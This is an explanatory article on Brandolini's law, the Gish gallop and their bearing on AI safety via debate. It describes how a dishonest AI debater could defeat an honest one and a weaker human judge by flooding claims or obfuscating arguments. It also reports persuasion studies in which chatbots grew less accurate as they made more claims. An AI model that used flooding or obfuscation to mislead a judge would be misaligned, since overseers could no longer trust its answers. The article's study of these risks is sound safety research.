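# Refutation cost asymmetry and the Gish gallop in AI debate

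## Cheap claims, costly refutations and AI debate

The claim that raw milk is more nutritious than pasteurised milk fits into one short sentence, but answering it takes longer. The answer has to concede that pasteurisation slightly lowers the levels of some vitamins (B1, B2, C and folate). It then has to add that heating can raise the level of vitamin A, that raw milk contains little of about half of those vitamins to begin with, that dairies can add vitamins back cheaply, and that the body takes up the protein in much the same way from either kind of milk. Husser (2025) gives this answer in *Disinformation From Within and Brandolini’s Law*, in response to a single remark in an essay on United States health policy by Vinay Prasad. Husser, a practising physician, had to look up a separate study for almost every clause of the answer.

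Refutation cost asymmetry is the gap between the effort needed to make a false claim and the effort needed to refute it. People have complained about it for centuries in politics and journalism. It is now also a technical question in AI safety, because one proposal for supervising very capable AI systems is to have two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either. If false claims take almost no effort and honest refutations take a lot, a dishonest AI might win such a debate by making a great many claims.

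### Brandolini's law

The best-known statement of the asymmetry is Brandolini's law, an internet adage named after the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini. In January 2013 he wrote on Twitter that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger than to produce it". He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched the journalist Marco Travaglio face the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi on a television talk show. The remark became popular in 2014, after someone posted a photograph of a conference talk in which Brandolini had used it.

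Jonathan Swift had made a similar complaint in *The Examiner* in 1710, writing that "Falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it". Swift was concerned with speed, because a lie has already had its effect by the time people learn the truth. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat came closer to Brandolini's point in 1845, when he protested that his opponents could state a half-truth in very few words, while he needed "long and dry dissertations" to show that it was incomplete.

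Nobody seems to have measured the factor of ten in Brandolini's law. Effectiviology's newsletter piece on misinformation, *Brandolini's Law*, describes the law as "a general observation, rather than an empirical fact" and offers a weaker version that holds more widely, namely that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Recorded cases give very different ratios. Prasad's essay runs to 2,300 words, and Husser needed over 9,000 to answer what he estimated were 80% of its errors, or nearly five words of reply for each word answered. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, said he spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that had taken its maker 15 minutes. If those were eight-hour days, the ratio is about 100 to 1. Neither case tests the law, because both men decided how thorough to be and chose targets that seemed worth the trouble, whereas most nonsense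 persuades nobody and goes unrefuted.

Sometimes a claim takes more work to make than to refute. A mathematician can often refute a bad proof of a famous conjecture in minutes by pointing to the line that fails, although its author may have worked on it for months. Short refutations can also be effective. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* summarises experiments by Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues and, separately, by Vraga and colleagues, in which refutations of up to 140 characters did more than bare retractions to undo the effect of false tweets of the same maximum length. But the participants read ready-made refutations, so the length of those refutations doesn't reflect the earlier work of finding out what was wrong with the claims.

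A refutation has a search cost (the work of finding the error) and a statement cost (the room it takes to explain the error to someone else). Either can be high without the other. Both were high for Husser, but a bug in a large computer program may take weeks to find and a single sentence to describe. The burden also falls mainly on people who care about being right. Someone willing to answer a sound objection with another made-up claim avoids both costs, which is one reason to expect the asymmetry to hurt an honest speaker more than a dishonest one.

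### The Gish gallop and flooding

Claims take little effort to make, so a speaker can use the Gish gallop, the tactic of making more weak or false claims than an opponent can answer in the time allowed. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term in 1994, after the creationist Duane Gish, who used the tactic in debates with scientists about evolution. The tactic is far older than its name. *Gish gallop* (2024), an entry on a website about word origins, dates the name's wider use to around 2010 and its use in electoral politics to 2012.

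One of the early examples of the Gish gallop outside creationism involved no time limit. In 2010 the physicist Greg Gbur used the term for a page on the website Conservapedia that listed 24 "counterexamples" to Einstein's theory of relativity. A physicist could have answered all 24 at leisure, but Gbur thought the list worked because readers would be impressed by the amount of apparent evidence and would not look closely at any of it. Flooding is the general tactic of winning by the number of claims or objections, whether or not anyone runs out of time, and the Gish gallop is its spoken form.

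The claims in a flood need not be false. *Gish gallop* uses the name "squid ink" for a flood of statements that are all accurate and relevant. The opponent cannot refute these statements and must instead show that together they do not establish the conclusion. A judge who punishes only falsehoods has no grounds for punishing the speaker.

### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People can train an AI system by rewarding good behaviour as long as they can recognise it, but an answer may be too complicated to check or contain a flaw too subtle to notice. The paper proposes that a second AI system point out the flaw, the first respond, and the exchange continue until the dispute is reduced to something a human can judge.

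In the simplest form of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning by playing against a copy of itself. After training, the debate can stop once the answers are given, because its purpose was to train a system that gives good answers.

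Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge would side with him. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches, average temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. If both are strong players, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

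The proposal rests on what the three researchers call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is nearly the opposite of Brandolini's law. If it is true, they hope that at equilibrium (where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone) both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie would give the opponent an easy win. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter, and do not present it as established.

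Part of their case for it is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question q. Suppose that one AI offers an argument x and H checks it. The pair can then settle any question that has an argument H is able to verify, which is the class known as NP. Now let a second AI reply with y. The first debater wins if

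∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some opening statement x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns may itself grow polynomially with the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

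The result is elegant, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If a false argument can be refuted, the opponent always finds the refutation, so the model leaves out the work of searching for it.

The experiment in the same paper leaves out a different part of the problem, because the dishonest player could not make extra claims. Two AI players saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else of the picture. Each player revealed exactly three pixels and could not falsify any of them. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures, whereas the judge working alone recognised 59.4% from six random pixels.

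In the original design, neither debater has to lie, and both may defend the same answer if they think it is right. Experimenters, however, often assign one debater a wrong answer to defend so that they can measure how often it wins. The other, called the honest debater, defends the correct answer with claims it believes are true.

Research on debate often uses consultancy as a comparison condition. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and nobody opposes it. A consultant can also flood a judge with claims, so researchers can compare the two conditions to find out whether an opponent reduces the effect of a flood.

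The other variation replaces the two rival answers with a single answer and a critic, the debater who checks or attacks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a company's software and a second AI that reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step and defends the result. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library of existing code, and says that the library does not behave as the first AI assumes. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company is running a different version. A human can check the version number quickly without reading the rest of the code.

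Either side can gain an advantage through volume in this format. An author can submit a change so sprawling that its one serious bug is hard to find, and a dishonest critic can raise thirty objections to a good program that the author must then check one by one.

### What a flood can exhaust

Flooding a debate with claims can defeat an honest debater by using up their room to reply, their capacity to search for errors, or the judge's attention. Discussions of the Gish gallop tend to treat these as one problem, although each needs a different remedy.

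The scientists on stage with Gish lacked speaking time. Suppose that each debater may use W words, that a false claim takes c words and that refuting it takes r. The dishonest debater can make W/c claims and the opponent can refute W/r of them, so the share refuted is c/r. At Husser's ratio of about five to one, about a fifth of the claims get an answer, and at Brandolini's ten to one, a tenth. This share does not depend on W, so giving both sides longer speeches does not help the honest side. The calculation assumes that every claim needs an answer. Irving and colleagues deny this, since in their version of debate it is enough to expose one flaw.

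A debater can lack the computing power to find a flaw in its opponent's argument even when it has unlimited room to reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who breaks an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to check. Both debaters may know that one of the subclaims must be false, but the honest one cannot say which. Researchers call a long argument whose flaw the opponent cannot locate with reasonable effort an obfuscated argument. An extra turn doesn't help the honest debater, because it has no specific error to point out. It needs more computing power, or rules that let it win without naming the faulty step. The danger also depends less on the number of false claims than on the number of places where one false claim could be. A crude gallop in which every second statement is wrong gives an honest debater plenty of errors to find.

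A judge with limited attention can lose the thread even when the honest debater has found every error and had time to explain it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a human who can follow only three at a time. They suggest that such a judge may still be good enough in theory, much as an amateur can check that each move in a game of Go is legal and then count the final score, but concede that real people judging this way may be weaker or more prone to error. Refutations also give the judge more to read. If the rules give the honest debater five times as many words as its opponent so that it can answer everything, the transcript is three times as long as it would be if both sides had the opponent's allowance.

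## The case that flooding beats an honest debater

Eugenie Scott named the Gish gallop in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), an essay that advised scientists not to debate creationists at all. She wrote that a well-prepared scientist occasionally won, but that most lost the audience and some never noticed. In one of her examples, a creationist tells the audience that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould has said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. Gould's remark was about how fast evolution happens, but the creationist uses it as though it were about whether evolution happens. The scientist has no simple factual error to correct, and has to separate the two questions and then explain to people who may know very little biology why a famous scientist's word would not settle either of them.

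A flat denial takes even less effort. A creationist needs only a few words to say that there are no transitional fossils, or that radiometric dating doesn't work. The scientist has time to answer only a handful of such claims, and Scott thought the audience then suffered from what she called the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. Listeners accept that the creationist was wrong about the fossils and the dating, but want to know why the scientist never answered the point about polonium halos (tiny rings of radiation damage in rock, which some creationists cite as evidence that the rock formed in an instant). The good answers help the scientist little, because the audience's attention moves to the claims left unanswered.

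Scott's evidence is her own long experience, and the debates she describes were not fair tests. Creationist groups usually issued the invitation and bused in their supporters, so much of the audience would have sided with Gish whatever the scientist said. But she was happy to face the same opponents on radio and television, where she could interrupt Gish, ask what else ought to be true if his claim were true, and show that it wasn't. In a formal debate he could talk for 45 minutes or an hour before anyone could object. Broadcast audiences were different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interruption, but it suggests that much of Gish's advantage came from speaking uninterrupted. Scott also proposed a debate format with short turns on agreed topics.

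An honest speaker can gallop too. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which Scott used to direct, describes a 1982 debate in Tucson in which the biologist Kenneth Miller flooded Gish with arguments, as Gish usually did to his opponents. If both sides can flood, the honest one won't necessarily lose, but the judge learns little about who is right.

### Twenty claims and a 300-word reply

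Suppose a dishonest debater gives a 300-word speech containing 20 false claims of 15 words each. The honest debater also has 300 words and needs 60 to refute a claim, so the reply answers 5 claims and leaves 15 unanswered. If Brandolini's factor of ten is right, each refutation takes 150 words, and the reply answers 2 claims and leaves 18. Refuting all 20 claims would take 1,200 words in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

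Real texts can be nearly this dense. A Popular Science writer checked the first 300 words of a polar ice article from Infowars, a website known for conspiracy theories, and found that essentially every sentence made a factual claim.

If there is a second round, the dishonest debater doesn't need to add new claims. It can spend its speech reminding the judge of the 15 claims that got no reply, voicing the "Yeah, but..." reaction itself.

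How much damage the remaining claims do depends on how the judge treats them. Suppose that the judge gives each of the 20 claims a one in ten chance of being true, treats these chances as independent, and thinks that any one true claim would decide the question for the dishonest side. Before the reply, the judge puts the probability that at least one claim is true at

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Five perfect refutations lower this to 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, and two lower it only to 85%, so the honest debater can win every exchange and still hardly change the judge's view.

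The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the claims are independent. A judge who has just seen all five of the claims examined refuted has good reason to doubt the other 15. If the judge gives each of those a one in a hundred chance, the probability that at least one is true drops to about 14%. A clever flooder would therefore choose claims that have little to do with each other, so that refuting one gives the judge little reason to doubt the others. Creationists had this advantage without planning for it, because evolution involves geology, biology, physics and astronomy, and a mistake about fossils doesn't obviously discredit an argument about radioactive decay.

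### What fact-checkers' delays measure

The illustration assumes how much work refutation takes. There is some evidence about this in practice, mostly on how late corrections arrive. *Hoaxy* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016) tracked false stories and fact-checks on Twitter and found that the sharing of fact-checks typically lagged that of misinformation by 10 to 20 hours.

More recent figures come from Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to readers only if the raters find it helpful. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7, so some waited far longer than most. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that the first note on posts about health took a median of 10.4 hours to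 appear, and that the raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) gives shorter medians for health posts, roughly six to seven hours for each stage.

A shortage of raters is a separate bottleneck. In *Beyond the Crowd*, 87.9% of the notes never received enough ratings for any verdict, even though people had already written these corrections.

On social media, the delay itself does harm. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note attached within 12 hours of a post prevented 673 reposts on average. A note attached after 23 to 47 hours prevented 95, and later notes made no detectable difference. This harm doesn't carry over to AI debate, because the judge waits for the reply before deciding.

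Delay is also a poor measure of work, since it includes the hours when nobody was looking at the claim. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined replies to posts that later received a note. The first fact-checking reply came after a median of six minutes, whereas the first note took 9.7 hours. This is evidence against a strong reading of Brandolini's law, because somebody was ready to object almost at once. But a stranger's objection is very different from a correction that people on different sides accept, which is closer to what a judge needs.

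*Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) comes closer to measuring labour, because its researchers timed volunteers checking claims. The times fell into two clusters. Volunteers could dismiss some claims with common sense, such as a report of a shark swimming on a freeway in Houston, while others needed detailed investigation. A single multiplier such as ten describes neither cluster well. An average would also understate the danger from a debater who chooses its claims, since it can make only claims that take a long time to check.

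Fact-checkers can reduce the effort of refutation by preparing. Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* describes how this British organisation checks political events as they happen. During an election campaign, over a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers kept a shared file of earlier verdicts, which reached 22,785 words by polling day. They could often answer a claim quickly because politicians mostly repeat claims they have made before. Refuting the claims still took a lot of work, but they did it once and in advance.

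The studies support the modest version of the adage, that refuting a claim often takes longer than making it. They don't test the factor of ten, because none of these figures includes the time spent making the false claims.

### What AI adds to the flood

A language model can write 20 new claims about almost any subject in seconds. Unlike politicians, it doesn't need to repeat itself from one debate to the next, so a file of old verdicts would be less useful against it. An honest AI debater can write just as quickly, which removes one of the handicaps of the scientists who faced Gish. But it still has to find and state each refutation, while the dishonest debater only needs claims that sound plausible. That difference remains when the two debaters are equally capable, and it is the main reason to think that flooding could still work in AI debates.

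There is also good evidence that people find a large number of claims persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot told to argue for it. The researchers also gave the chatbot one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, to appeal to moral values, or to present facts and evidence. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

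Chatbots told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting opinion by 10.6 percentage points compared with the control group, against 8.3 points for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could. The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Across all conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

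The extra claims were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. These figures imply that inaccurate claims rose from about two per conversation to more than nine.

Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims had an additional effect once they controlled for the total number of claims. A persuader who makes more claims apparently persuades more because of the volume, and also makes more mistakes. This is enough for a dishonest debater, which has run out of true claims that favour its answer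 and only needs false ones to persuade as well as true ones.

An AI can also flood without being told to. In another part of the study, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring draft. The changes were small. With open-source models that the researchers had tuned for conversation, this method raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points. Although the drafts were selected only for persuasiveness, it also added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

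Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. The strongest were 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win £1,000. The chatbots were still 4.6 points more persuasive. A chatbot's average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's was 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The debaters could not paste in prepared text, which may have slowed them down.

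The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coached debaters came within 4.1 points of the unrestricted chatbots. In the same experiment, the researchers made some chatbots write messages about as long as the debaters' and at about the same speed. These chatbots made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

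This is the best evidence that volume matters, although it doesn't show how. The restriction changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so any of the three could be responsible. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen group averages are a small sample, and the correlation fits several explanations. Each claim might add a little persuasion, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a given person. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would make the effect similar to verbosity bias, the tendency to favour a longer text when the extra length adds nothing.

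The participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their impression that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The AI's effect faded with time, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading offers little protection in AI debate, because the judge picks a winner straight away.

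In both studies the chatbot had no opponent. Participants could argue back, but nobody had the job of checking the chatbot's claims and pointing out the false ones. Debate researchers call this setup consultancy. The studies also measured opinions about policy, where there may be no correct answer, whereas the judge in an AI debate usually has to decide which of two answers is right. So they show that a flood of claims can change an unaided listener's opinion, but not what happens when an opponent replies. A defender of the flooding view would say that the opponent may not have room to answer enough of the claims. If refuting a claim takes four times as many words as making it, as in the first illustration, an opponent with the same word limit could answer only about nine claims out of 37.

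### The flood of reports at curl

Software maintainers have had to deal with a real flood of machine-written claims. Billions of devices use curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw in it, and from 2019 the project paid rewards for genuine ones. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by July about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", or worthless text from a language model, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities.

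Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With one real vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each one it confirmed. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, and eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote. His figures are rough estimates and cover bad reports by humans as well as by machines, but they measure labour directly, unlike the delays on X.

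Catching a bad reporter did not help much. HackerOne, the website that received the reports, lowers a user's reputation after a worthless report, but the user can open a new account. AI debate has an advantage because the judge sees the same two debaters from start to finish and can hold an early falsehood against the one who told it. The bug reports were also getting longer. Stenberg complained in an interview for RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* that the team was spending more time than ever and getting less out of it than ever.

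The project stopped paying rewards in February 2026. That April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the slop had gone and that 15 to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all were made using AI. He later put the rate at more than one a day. The strain on the maintainers had grown even though the reports were now mostly accurate. In *ignore the slop*, he describes reports that run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. He explains that the team cannot ignore them because some describe real flaws, and curl's users would be less safe if nobody read them.

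The curl team announced in *curl summer of bliss* that it would accept no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. From 26 October it required people to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders could share the work. Stenberg said the only reason for this change was the huge number of reports.

The maintainers were in a harder position than a debate judge. They had to check every report, because any one of them might describe a dangerous flaw, whereas a judge only has to settle one question. They also had no opposing AI to find the weak point in each report and show it to them. But they had no word or time limit, and most of the people who wrote to them were trying to help, while a dishonest debater would choose claims that take as long as possible to check.

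Even a well-meant flood needs careful reading. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a November 2026 email in which an automated service run by Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The project had asked for the scan. Over the following days, the maintainers confirmed five of the vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and making the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it described.

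## The case that one refutation is enough

The curl maintainers could not stop at the first false claim in the emailed list of 45, because the other 44 did not depend on it. If the email had made a single argument in 45 steps, each depending on the one before, one false step would have been enough to refute it. People who expect debate to withstand flooding have this kind of argument in mind. When a conclusion needs every one of its supporting claims, a debater who adds claims gives the opponent more places to look for a mistake that would defeat the argument.

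Suppose a dishonest debater's answer needs all 20 of its claims, and the opponent has a 10% chance of refuting each claim, independently of the others. The opponent then has an 88% chance of refuting at least one. If the answer needed only 5 claims, the chance would be 41%. The opponent also needs far fewer words than in the earlier illustration, because its best refutation is enough and takes only 60 of its 300 words.

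Irving and colleagues want the judge to apply this principle even when a debater has given several arguments, so that exposing a flaw in one of them is enough. They contrast this with competitive debating, where a speaker loses credit for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. They prefer their rule because a debate can be short only if it follows one line of argument, as in the holiday example. If every point needed a reply, the debaters would have to follow every line.

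### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Following one line of argument only helps if it ends at something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues show how this can work when the task is counting primes. In a small case, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her also give a count for each half of the range. If she truthfully says that four primes lie below 8, she has to say that three lie between 8 and 15, where there are only two. Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the second range. She then claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob points to the second pair, and Alice, who has to say which number is prime, picks 15. She loses because the judge can see that 15 is 3 times 5.

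The judge only had to add small numbers and test one of them. Alice could choose where to put the false count, but two correct counts cannot add up to a wrong total, so she had to lie again about one half at every split. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about a million numbers takes about 20 splits. The same method works for a long calculation. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

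Irving and colleagues think debaters can also narrow a dispute about an ordinary argument, which has no range to split. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They go on until they disagree about one small inference, such as whether a fourth statement follows from three they both accept. The judge may be able to check that inference without understanding the technical terms.

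Because Alice promises that she has found the *first* mistake, she can't move on to another lemma if Bob successfully defends this one. She has already accepted everything before it and made her case depend on it. The promise therefore stops a dishonest critic from flooding a sound proof with objections. The three researchers still expected readers to feel uneasy about the example. They did not know how well people check statements containing words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in an inference that only looks logical.

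The researchers also tried an informal game with people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel per debate. In their example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is defending "dog", says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game, but they ran no formal experiment. Some disputes would also be hard to settle with one pixel. For example, whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but one pixel cannot show that a thin line is a whisker.

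### Cross-examination

Cross-examination narrows the dispute in one turn, whereas the prime-counting game takes many. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use this technique to work out how little of a debate a judge needs to read. They cite *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, which describes research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how non-experts can get correct answers from experts.

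They study debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect, in the question's input and the debate transcript together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays its best. The length of the transcript does not count.

Their version of cross-examination concerns a yes-or-no question that a known circuit can answer. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one according to a simple rule. Alice claims that the answer is no and writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or names one gate whose output he claims does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message to learn which gate he means, then reads three more bits: the output Alice wrote for that gate and the gate's two inputs. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, so Bob wins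 if Alice wrote an output of 1 and the inputs are 1 and 0. If her output is right, she wins. Bob can also win by pointing to the final gate if Alice's work ends in yes.

When Alice's answer is true, she can copy out the real computation, and Bob has no error to point to. When it is false, the real computation ends in yes, so she can only reach no by writing a false output somewhere. It takes log₂(s) bits to name one gate out of s, which gives the bound

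debate query complexity ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

For a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰ gates), the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to find the gate and 3 to check it. A computation twice as long needs 24 bits, and one a thousand times as long needs about 33. Bob has used 20 bits to refute the more than a million that Alice wrote, so Brandolini's law fails here, at least for the effort of stating a refutation.

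Writing everything out in advance makes this possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a game in which the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to trace back, until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge then reads one bit for every layer of the circuit and one more at the end. If a million gates each depend on the one before, the judge reads about a million bits instead of 23.

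Cross-examination can also spare a judge from processing a whole transcript. Alice carries out the judge's calculation, writing down every step, and Bob points to any step she got wrong. If the calculation takes m gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(m) + 3 bits. The researchers use this to show that, for every question debate can settle efficiently in theory, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. No protocol can do much better, since a question that depends on all n bits of its input requires the judge to read at least log₂(n) bits.

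Their summary slightly overstates this result. For an input of a million bits, they put the judge's reading at around 20 queries, "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. Twenty is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million, but the bound depends on the size of the judge's calculation. If the number of gates that calculation needs is the square of the input's length, the bound is 43 bits, which is still less than six characters of ordinary computer text.

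### What the theorem assumes

Like the PSPACE result, the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it accounts for the effort of stating a refutation but not of finding one. A real debater may fail to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists a protocol that avoids this problem among the things developers would need before relying on debate.

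Everyone also has to agree in advance what the steps are and how each one follows from its inputs. Few spoken arguments meet this condition. When a creationist quotes Stephen Jay Gould on the fossil record, the scientist has to work out what the quotation is supposed to prove before pointing to the step that fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the small bound still holds when the judge is a large language model, because the debaters then don't have a known circuit for its reasoning.

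The theoretical judge reads only the few bits that the rules direct it to, so a million persuasive bits elsewhere in the transcript have no effect on the verdict. A person who reads the whole debate may be swayed by volume, and experiments are needed to measure how much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not run debates between language models, and they list that test among their open problems.

Each step must also be right or wrong by itself. Irving and colleagues point out that this condition fails when a process involves chance. If Alice claims to have simulated a thousand tosses of a fair coin and reports a thousand heads, Bob has no single false step to name, because each toss could have come up heads, although the whole record is too improbable to believe. Here he can point to the total number of heads. The researchers doubt that every random process has a similar statistic that would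 expose a false record, and they left how to design a suitable debate as an open problem.

### Joint and separate supports

Whether one refutation is enough depends mainly on how the claims support the conclusion. Claims are joint supports when the conclusion needs all of them. For example, a program gives the right result only if it reads the right data, sorts them correctly and prints the right line, so one proven bug is enough to show that the program is faulty. Claims are separate supports when each is a reason for the conclusion by itself, so refuting one does not weaken the others.

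A Gish gallop consists largely of separate arguments for the same conclusion. The creationists' claims about fossils, radiometric dating and polonium halos are three different reasons to doubt the standard account of life and the Earth, so Scott's audiences could accept a refutation of one and still say "Yeah, but...". If each of 20 such claims would be enough on its own to establish the conclusion, the honest debater has to refute all 20.

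Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits included a small test of this difference. In the version described earlier, the dishonest player had to name one wrong digit in advance, so everything it revealed had to fit that digit. In another version, it made no such commitment and won if the judge settled on any of the nine wrong digits. Without the commitment, the honest player's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the players revealed six pixels in total, and from 85.2% to 59.7% when they revealed four. The players revealed true pixels instead of making claims, so the figures don't carry over to spoken debate, but they do show that the dishonest player in this experiment gained from having several ways to win.

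Much real evidence lies between the two cases. Suppose a debater offers five independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds that its answer is right. If the odds start even, the five together raise them to 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. Refuting one piece lowers the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. The refutation is correct and the judge has good reason to count it, but it barely changes the probability that the answer is right. Irving and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak piece of evidence only if the debater had overstated its strength. They say this needs to be tested in experiments, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

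Another of their suggestions is to make a debater state what all the evidence adds up to, which turns a list of separate supports into one claim that can be refuted. The opponent may challenge any part of that summary. If a debater says that 12 of 20 studies support its answer when only 9 do, it must misdescribe at least three studies, and the opponent can challenge one of those. As in prime counting, a false total requires a false entry. The researchers say that the method is sound when the judge can combine the considerations by something as simple as addition, but that they don't know whether it gives the right result in general.

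The judge can also impose a joint structure on a debater's points by ruling against anyone who has made a misleading one. A flooder would then lose the debate if even its weakest claim were shown to be misleading. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find this unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. A strict version of the rule could also punish honest mistakes. A bad proof can end in a true theorem, and a debater with the right answer could lose because of one careless step in defending it.

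### Is criticism cheaper than creation?

Elliot Temple, whose philosophy of Critical Fallibilism builds on the work of Karl Popper, makes a more general case for the critic. In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* (2026), he argues that criticism is easier than proof because a proof has to deal with every possibility, while a criticism needs only one error. One white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but a million black ravens do not prove it. Similarly, a single engine fault can make an aeroplane crash, however many good features it has.

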